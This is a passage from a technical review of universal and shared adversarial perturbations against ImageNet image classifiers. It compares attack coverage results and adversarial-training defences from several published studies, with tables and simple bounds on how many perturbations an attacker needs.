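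With Shafahi and colleagues' loss, two separate perturbations cover 76% of images, barely more than one alone and well below the 93% given by the independence formula. A jointly trained pair covers 85%, still below the 92% expected under independence, so the two still fail on many of the same images. Joint training lowers each member's own fooling rate by only one to three points, much less than the gain in coverage.

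The pair's coverage also gives a rough idea of what many separate runs would achieve. Suppose that $p(x)$ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for chances between 0 and 1. Under the curve that matches both the 73.8% average and the 76% for two runs, five separate runs would cover about 78.5% of images, close to the 77.6% that Li and colleagues measured with a selection network. A hundred runs would cover about 84%. The estimate for a hundred depends heavily on the assumed curve, but it is consistent with the data, in which most images are either easy or hard for every run of the same attack.

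Five perturbations help less when the attacker has no access to the target network. Li and colleagues trained sets on one network and tested them on the other five. At a budget of 10, a set trained jointly on ResNet-50 fooled that network on 98.1% of images and the other networks on 72.5% on average, compared with 66.4% for a single perturbation. Sets trained on ViT averaged 46.3% on the other networks, compared with 37.3% for one perturbation. Li and colleagues believe that the selection network also transfers well, but these averages don't separate failures caused by a bad choice from failures on images that none of the five could fool.

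### One perturbation that gives many images chosen labels

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, asks how many images one perturbation can control if the attacker chooses a separate wrong label for each. For images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with chosen labels $t_1,\dots,t_n$, Fort minimises the average cross-entropy

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H\big(f(x_i+v),t_i\big)$$

over a single perturbation $v$, using Adam. The method is an ordinary targeted attack, except that all images share the perturbation and each has its own target.

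Most of the experiments use a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with targets drawn at random from its 1,000 classes. The images are enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, not ImageNet photographs. After 200 steps, the attack succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160. In larger batches it failed on some images but succeeded on more in total, probably because the optimiser could concentrate on the easier ones. The loss also keeps rewarding extra confidence on images that already have their target label, which may waste effort.

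To measure the effect of resolution, Fort resized 1,024 pictures to a given width, added a perturbation of the same width, and enlarged the result to 224 × 224 pixels for the network. At higher resolutions, one perturbation controlled more images and needed a smaller maximum change per pixel. Judging by eye, Fort found that the number of images one perturbation could control grew with the logarithm of the resolution. Each doubling of the width would then add a fixed number of images, although it quadruples the number of values the attacker can adjust.

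Fort set no limit on the size of the perturbation. Even at the highest resolution, the maximum change was large compared with the usual limit of 8 out of 255, so the result does not show that one perturbation could control 160 images within that limit.

A simple model links the number of images to the surroundings of each image in pixel space. Suppose that an image has $N$ separate regions within reach, each belonging to one of $C$ classes at random. A random perturbation takes all $n$ images to their targets with probability $C^{-n}$, so the attacker can expect to find one that works as long as

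$$N\,C^{-n}\ge 1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\le\frac{\log N}{\log C}.$$

With 100 images and 1,000 classes, $N$ is about $10^{300}$. Fort concludes that training a network on every dangerous neighbour of an image is hopeless. But the estimate assumes that the regions around different images are unrelated, and universal perturbations work because those regions are related for many images.

Other tests changed the network. Fort averaged the scores of up to ten small CIFAR-10 networks and found that the more networks he averaged, the fewer images in a batch of 128 a shared perturbation could attack successfully. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with randomly shuffled labels was easier to attack than one trained on the real labels.

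#### Why known images are an easier target than new ones

Fort's perturbations work on a fixed list of images, and Fort did not test them on others. A targeted attack of this kind leaves little to test, because the target labels are random and a new image has none assigned. A fair test would be whether the perturbations change a new image's label to any wrong one, but they can fit the list without doing that.

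The attacker also has far more freedom than fitting the list requires. Choosing one of 1,000 labels for each of 160 images takes about 1,600 bits. Even at a budget of 10, a perturbation has 150,528 values with 21 options each, so it can hold about 660,000 bits. Many perturbations could fit such a list without sharing anything that works on other images.

A universal perturbation has to exploit something that photographs share, while a multi-attack can exploit differences between the particular images it targets. Experiments with random noise show this. Fort could control noise images as easily as CIFAR-10 pictures, but when Zhang and colleagues trained universal perturbations on noise, these did clearly worse on ImageNet photographs than perturbations trained on real pictures.

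The images must differ enough for one perturbation to send them to different labels. Fort tested this with 64 copies of one picture, each with different random noise added. With weak noise, the copies were too similar. The copies behaved like 64 unrelated pictures only when the noise was so strong that the network no longer recognised the original.

An attacker who knew all 50,000 validation images in advance could divide them into 313 lists of at most 160 and train one multi-attack per list. If Fort's result held for these photographs, the attacker could give every image its own chosen label. This would not help with a new photograph, because the attacker would not know which of the 313 perturbations, if any, gives it the desired label.

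### The ImageNet results side by side

The table collects the main results, using ResNet-50 wherever possible. The rows for Li and colleagues use Shafahi and colleagues' loss, and the two coverage figures are the ones calculated for pairs from sets of three.

| Experiment | Stored | How an image gets its perturbation | Network | Budget (ℓ∞) | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 1 | Same for all | ResNet-152 | 10 | Fooling rate | 84.0% |
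| Mopuri and colleagues | One generator | Same for all, averaged over 100 samples | ResNet-50 | 10 | Fooling rate | 86.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 1,000 | By true class | ResNet-50 | 10 | Fooling rate | 33.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | Same for all | ResNet-50 | 6 | Fooling rate | 73.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 2, separate | Whichever works | ResNet-50 | 6 | Coverage | 76% |
| Li and colleagues | 2, joint | Whichever works | ResNet-50 | 6 | Coverage | 85% |
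| Li and colleagues | 5, separate | Selection network | ResNet-50 | 6 | Fooling rate | 77.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 5, joint | Selection network | ResNet-50 | 2 | Fooling rate | 24.7% |
| Li and colleagues | 5, joint | Selection network | ResNet-50 | 6 | Fooling rate | 87.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 5, joint | Selection network | ResNet-50 | 10 | Fooling rate | 98.1% |
| Fort | 1 | Same for all on a fixed list | ResNet-50 | No limit | Chosen label on training images | 100% of up to about 160 images |

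Of these groups, only Li and colleagues vary the number of shared perturbations on all 1,000 classes. Their main comparisons use one and five, the overlap test uses three, and both papers analyze the number further. They say the number is usually no larger than 100.

The other experiments keep the number of perturbations fixed or test it on smaller datasets. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five perturbations for GoogLeNet but compared only their directions. Frecon and colleagues varied the number of atoms from two to twenty, but on a small CIFAR-10 network. The abstract for Patracone and colleagues' later method of combining shared directions mentions ImageNet but doesn't give a number. Benz and colleagues ran their class-wise tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten ImageNet classes. Results on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to ImageNet, which has larger images and more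 classes.

### Whether the number of classes matters

In Li and colleagues' experiments, five perturbations at a budget of 10 fooled six networks on at least 97.7% of images from 1,000 classes. An untargeted attacker at that budget therefore needs far fewer than one perturbation per class.

Dominant labels help explain why each class doesn't need its own perturbation. On VGG-F, Mopuri and colleagues found that 173 labels made up 95% of the network's predictions under the 2016 perturbation. Images from hundreds of classes move to the same few labels.

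Training on very few images gives a more demanding test, because most classes then contribute nothing. In the supplement to *Understanding Adversarial Examples* (2020), Zhang and colleagues trained a targeted perturbation for VGG-16 on ten ImageNet images. It fooled the network on 87.1% of images and caused 66.0% to be given the chosen label. Ten images cover at most ten classes, or 1% of the validation set, so nearly all the successes were on classes absent from the ten images. This is much better evidence than the 2016 result with 500 images, where the successes could in principle all have been on classes in the sample.

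Shafahi and colleagues' attack on Inception-V3 became markedly stronger once there were more training images than classes, which suggested that the number of classes might matter. Zhang and colleagues' perturbations showed no such threshold, with fooling rates of 92.3%, 93.6% and 93.2% for 100, 1,000 and 5,000 images. Mopuri and colleagues' generator for ResNet-152 did need more data, but it kept improving far beyond one image per class. Its fooling rate rose from 61.5% with 1,000 images to 78.2% with 4,000 and 91.2% with 50,000. The amount of data an attack needs seems to depend more on the method than on the number of classes.

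Having more classes may even make an untargeted attack easier. A single perturbation left ResNet-18 with 49.0% accuracy on Benz and colleagues' ten-class version of ImageNet, while Shafahi and colleagues' attack left ResNet-152 with 16.4% on all 1,000 classes. The networks and training differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. A plausible reason is that ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the attack succeeds if the network mistakes one terrier for another, whereas with ten broad classes the network has to mistake a dog for something else.

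#### Uneven classes

A shared set might still need extra perturbations for classes where the others rarely work. Under Gupta and colleagues' formula, the fooling rate on VGG-16 was below 20% in 77 classes. If every perturbation worked equally poorly on those classes, a shared set could not exceed about 94% coverage.

Li and colleagues' jointly trained sets get beyond it. At a budget of 10, they failed on 300 to 750 of the 50,000 validation images for VGG-16, depending on the loss. Each class has 50 validation images, so a class with a fooling rate below 20% must contain at least 41 of these failures. At most 18 classes can therefore fall below 20%, and at most seven for the best set. This means most of the 77 classes were hard for Gupta and colleagues' formula and not for shared perturbations in general.

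On ResNet-50 at a budget of 6, the set that reached a fooling rate of 87.6% failed on about 6,200 images. If these failures were concentrated in certain classes, as many as 151 classes could have fooling rates below 20%, and more shared perturbations might be needed in this setting. Fooling rates for each class would show whether the failures cluster this way.

#### Tighter budgets

The budget matters a great deal. On ResNet-50 with Zhang and colleagues' loss, one perturbation fooled 21.6% of images at a budget of 2. Five perturbations this effective could have fooled every image if each had worked on different images, and would have fooled 70% if their successes had been independent. Five trained jointly fooled 29.0%.

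One likely reason is that some images lie so close to a decision boundary that almost any perturbation changes their predicted label. At a budget of 10, random perturbations fool networks on 8% to 10% of images. At a small budget, images near a boundary may make up much of what each shared perturbation fools the network on, so adding more perturbations gains little.

These results don't show that the number of classes makes small budgets difficult. To test this, researchers could train the same network on 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the same picture size and number of training images, and measure coverage as L increases. If the L needed for 95% coverage rose in proportion to the number of classes, a shared set would lose its main advantage at small budgets.

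#### Targeted goals

The number of classes does set a minimum when the attacker wants to give any image any wrong label. A network returns one label per image, so trying L fixed perturbations on an image, one at a time, can produce at most L different labels. Reaching all 999 wrong labels therefore takes at least 999 perturbations, however well they are trained.

Varying the strength of a perturbation can overcome this limit. Fort trained one perturbation for a picture of an aeroplane so that adding it one to five times produced five different chosen labels. By combining two perturbations in different whole-number amounts, Fort chose the labels of 288 versions of one picture. Both results used large perturbation budgets and pictures from training, and neither shows that the method would work on new photographs.

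Mahmood and Elhamifar added perturbations together for networks that list several objects at once. This avoids storing a perturbation for every combination of labels, but the number stored still grows with the number of labels.

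## Classifiers trained to resist shared perturbations

Li and colleagues needed only five perturbations at a budget of 10, but the networks they attacked had seen only ordinary photographs in training. A defender can also train a network on perturbed images. This is called adversarial training, and in its usual form it repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and, with the network's weights fixed, search for a perturbation of each image that raises the loss as much as the budget allows.
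2. Add the perturbations to the images and keep the true labels.
3. Change the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

The defender computes new perturbations for every batch. Earlier defences against universal perturbations, including the one from 2016, trained networks on a stored collection of perturbations and helped only slightly. Mummadi and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted to the collection.

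Training on image-specific perturbations also protects against shared ones, because at the same budget a shared set of any size can fool the network only on images where some image-specific perturbation would too. But the search in step 1 is slow, and at large budgets the training may not work. Shafahi and colleagues wrote that no ImageNet network could resist untargeted image-specific perturbations at a budget of 10, so they trained networks against universal perturbations only, which is an easier task.

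### Updating one perturbation alongside the network

Universal adversarial training looks for weights $w$ that keep the loss low under the worst single perturbation:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(w,x_i+\delta).$$

Computing a strong universal perturbation from scratch for every batch would take far too long, so Shafahi and colleagues keep one perturbation and improve it throughout training. For each batch, they update the weights once, then move every value of the perturbation by ε in the direction that raises the loss and clip the result to the budget. A value can cross from one limit to the other in two such steps, which helps the perturbation adapt as the network changes.

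This takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A faster version computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbation in the same backward pass, so it adds almost no time. The group tested both on AlexNet with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and a budget of 10, and computed a new universal attack for each trained network.

| Training of AlexNet | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under universal attack |
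|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal, separate updates | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Universal, shared backward pass | 48.4% | 28.3% |

The defence lowers clean accuracy by about seven points and prevents most of the damage. The version that needs less computation lowers clean accuracy slightly more and protects much less.

On ResNet-101, accuracy under attack rose from 7.2% to 74.4%. Shafahi and colleagues give no clean accuracy for the defended network, but an ordinary ResNet-101 classifies about 77% of clean images correctly. The defended network under attack is therefore only about three points less accurate than an ordinary one on clean images, compared with 14 points for AlexNet. A larger network may have more capacity to learn both to classify images and to resist perturbations. The attack may also have been too weak to find the perturbations that still work.

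### Groups of images that share a perturbation

Mummadi and colleagues doubt that a slowly updated perturbation can keep up with the network as it trains. In their shared adversarial training, the defender divides each batch of $d$ images into groups of $s$ and computes a new perturbation for each group. With $s=1$ this is ordinary adversarial training, and with $s=d$ the whole batch shares one perturbation.

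Let $\rho^{(s)}$ be the highest average loss an attacker can cause when groups of $s$ images share a perturbation, and $\rho_{\mathrm{uni}}$ the highest loss from one perturbation for all images. Then

$$\rho^{(1)}\ge\rho^{(2)}\ge\rho^{(4)}\ge\dots\ge\rho^{(d)}\ge\rho_{\mathrm{uni}},$$

provided that each larger group consists of two smaller ones. Merging two groups cannot help the attacker, who could already have given both the same perturbation. Training with a larger $s$ therefore prepares the network for something closer to a universal attack. It takes no longer than ordinary adversarial training, because the program still processes every image once per gradient step. With the five steps used on ImageNet, that is about six times the computation of normal training.

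The group tested the method on 200 ImageNet classes with a wide residual network, WRN-50-2. They measured robustness as the smallest budget at which their attack found a single perturbation that made the network misclassify at least 75% of the validation images. All the defended networks in the table were trained only on perturbed images.

| Images per perturbation | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Budget needed for 75% errors |
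|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 74.8% | 20.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 71.8% | 23.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 66.7% | 28.9 |
| 32 | 2 | 77.4% | 14.9 |
| 32 | 10 | 72.7% | 25.6 |
| 32 | 14 | 70.0% | 28.9 |

Training with perturbations shared across groups of 32 raised the required budget from 8.4 to 14.9 with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and to 25.6 with a loss of about five points. At the highest robustness in the table, it kept clean accuracy 3.3 points higher than training with a separate perturbation for each image. At a clean accuracy of about 75%, the two methods were equally robust.

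A stronger attack might succeed with smaller budgets than these. The ImageNet attack took only 20 gradient steps, compared with 200 in the same team's CIFAR-10 tests. Some results are also erratic. In another series with groups of 32, measured robustness fell from 17.4 to 12.7 when the training budget was raised from 6 to 8, then rose to 18.7 at a budget of 10.

If $n$ images are split into groups of $s$ and each group shares one perturbation, the attacker uses a set of $L=n/s$ perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues group the images at random, but an attacker with a shared set can give each image the perturbation that works best on it. A shared set of $n/s$ perturbations can therefore do at least as much damage as the random groups the network trained on.

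A defence tuned to universal perturbations may also weaken as L grows. Mummadi and colleagues saw a trade-off of this kind on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. They measured the budget needed to make the network output a chosen false scene. For a universal perturbation, it was 62.5 after ordinary adversarial training and 111.7 after shared training. For image-specific perturbations, it was 11 after ordinary training and 5.9 after shared training.

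The researchers' explanation is that an image-specific perturbation can erase parts of the picture, such as the edges of a windowsill, while a universal one can only add patterns. Training against shared perturbations mostly teaches the network to ignore added patterns. Perturbations in a large shared set, each used on only a few images, could probably erase some parts too.

### Training with one perturbation per class

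A single universal perturbation harms some classes much more than others, so training against it exposes the network to strong attacks on some classes and weak attacks on others. Benz and colleagues therefore keep one perturbation for each class, add it to the training images of that class, and update the network and the perturbations together. This requires knowing each image's true class, which the defender has from the training labels. They see the same requirement as ruling out class-wise perturbations for an attacker.

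They compared this with their own version of Shafahi and colleagues' method. Each pair in the table gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under a universal attack.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | One universal perturbation | One per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 96.2% / 20.2% | 94.4% / 89.8% | 94.9% / 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 81.9% / 5.4% | 76.0% / 71.8% | 77.1% / 74.0% |
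| Ten ImageNet classes, WRN-50 | 97.6% / 49.6% | 89.0% / 81.3% | 91.0% / 90.4% |

In every row, class-wise training gave higher accuracy than training with one universal perturbation, both on clean images and under attack. On a smaller network, ResNet-18, it reduced clean accuracy slightly more on CIFAR-10 and the ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy under attack on WRN-28-10 rose by 5.0 points with ten classes but only 2.2 with a hundred. The group didn't run the method on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the gain could be even smaller.

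The network trained against ten or a hundred different universal perturbations but was tested against only one. Its 94.8% accuracy under that one doesn't show how accurate it would be if the attacker could choose among ten.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a later method that also builds perturbations for separate categories. The survey reports that in tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this method defended better against universal perturbations than earlier methods and took less training time, but it gives no figures.

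### How many perturbations a defended network could withstand

Results for one perturbation do set a minimum for L. Suppose that no single perturbation within the budget fools the network on more than a share $q$ of the images, and that image-specific perturbations fool it on a share $A$. Then

$$\text{coverage of } L \text{ perturbations}\ \le\ \min(Lq,\,A).$$

The first limit holds because $L$ perturbations fool the most images when no two of them fool the same one. An attacker who wants to reach a share $c$ therefore needs at least $c/q$ perturbations. The second limit applies to sets of any size, so if $A$ is below $c$, no shared set can reach $c$.

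The attack lowered the defended AlexNet's accuracy from 49.5% to 42.0%, a drop of 7.5 points. If each perturbation could spoil 7.5% of the images, an attacker would need at least seven to spoil 95% of those the network classifies correctly. The same rough calculation gives a minimum of three for the defence that takes less computation. On the ordinary AlexNet, one perturbation already spoils at least 93% of the correctly classified images. Real perturbations spoil some of the same images, which would raise the minimums of seven and three, and a stronger attack would lower them.

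Very small drops in accuracy give less reliable estimates. After class-wise training, the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.1 points, which would imply a minimum of about 900 perturbations. But the attack might have caused errors on 1% of the images and corrected errors on another 0.9%, in which case the minimum would be 91.

For one CIFAR-10 network, Shafahi and colleagues also tested image-specific attacks. After universal training, the network classified 93.5% of clean images correctly and 91.8% under a universal attack, but only 17.2% under an image-specific one. For most images, some perturbation within the budget still worked, but no single perturbation worked on many of them. By the same calculation, a shared set would need at least 45 members to match the image-specific attack, and it might need thousands. These figures don't show whether accuracy would fall mostly in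 the first hundred perturbations or only near the end.

### Shared directions after adversarial training

A small shared set works best when many images are vulnerable in the same few directions, as they are in undefended networks. Gupta and colleagues tested whether adversarial training changes this in small networks trained on MNIST digits. They collected image-specific perturbations from part of the test set, found the five directions that best matched them, and drew random vectors from the space those directions span. On the rest of the test set, these vectors fooled the undefended network on 36% of images and the adversarially trained one on 1.7%.

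The singular values also fell more slowly after adversarial training, so the image-specific perturbations pointed in more varied directions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that images no longer share these directions and that a single vector therefore cannot have a high fooling rate. If fixed perturbations could do no better than these random vectors, covering 95% of the digits would take at least three perturbations for the undefended network and 56 for the trained one. A chosen vector should do better than a random one, so the real minimums are probably lower.

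The fall to 1.7% may also have occurred because an adversarially trained network resists image-specific perturbations too, leaving fewer digits that any perturbation can fool. Training may therefore have lowered $q$, $A$ or both. An attacker can make up for a lower $q$ with a larger set, but no set is large enough if $A$ is too low. Separating the two effects requires measuring the image-specific fooling rate on the same trained network at the same budget.

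MNIST cannot settle the question for ImageNet, mainly because most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so a network can remove much of a perturbation by rounding dark greys to black and light greys to white. Photographs contain every shade in between, and this rounding would destroy them. An ImageNet network may therefore remain vulnerable to image-specific attacks after training that stops universal ones, as the CIFAR-10 network did. Intermediate-sized sets of shared perturbations would then matter much more than on MNIST.

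ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes and much more varied pictures. It would be more useful to train shared sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 perturbations on an adversarially trained ImageNet network and measure their coverage directly than to repeat Gupta and colleagues' test on that network.

### Recent tests on robust ImageNet networks

Much recent work on universal attacks still targets undefended networks. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), for example, uses ordinary versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 as its main targets.

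*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* includes robust ImageNet networks, some of them vision transformers. Its attack computes one targeted universal perturbation without access to the network under attack. It produced the chosen label on an average of 67.1% of images for undefended networks, but on only 5.9% to 12.2% for eight robust ones. The robust networks lost little clean accuracy, scoring between 72.6% and 81.5%. The undefended average is probably for a budget of 32 out of 255, since a separate test at 16 gave an average of 30.4%. An attacker with access to a robust network's weights could probably do better, so these rates are a poor estimate of $q$.

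In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) repair networks that are already trained. They noticed that a targeted universal perturbation concentrates the activity in the network's late layers on a few features. Their method alters clean images to produce the same concentration and trains the network to still classify them correctly. It uses at most 5% of the training images and took eight minutes for ResNet-50. The table shows the results at a budget of 10.

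| Network | Clean accuracy lost | Targeted success before repair | After repair, old perturbations | After repair, new perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2 points | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| VGG-19 | 4 points | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 3 points | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% |

The last column is the fairer test because the attacker computes new perturbations for the repaired network. The defence still helps a great deal in that test, but much less than the results with the old perturbations suggest.

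The repair is less effective against untargeted attacks, the kind for which a small shared set works best on undefended networks. Perturbations computed before the repair still fooled ResNet-50 on 26.7% of images, GoogLeNet on 40.8% and VGG-19 on 55.9%. The repair also lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 to 6.6 points. Sun and colleagues report no untargeted attack computed for the repaired networks. Even at these fooling rates, 95% coverage would take at least four perturbations for ResNet-50, three for GoogLeNet and two for VGG-19, so five might still be enough if they fooled sufficiently different images.
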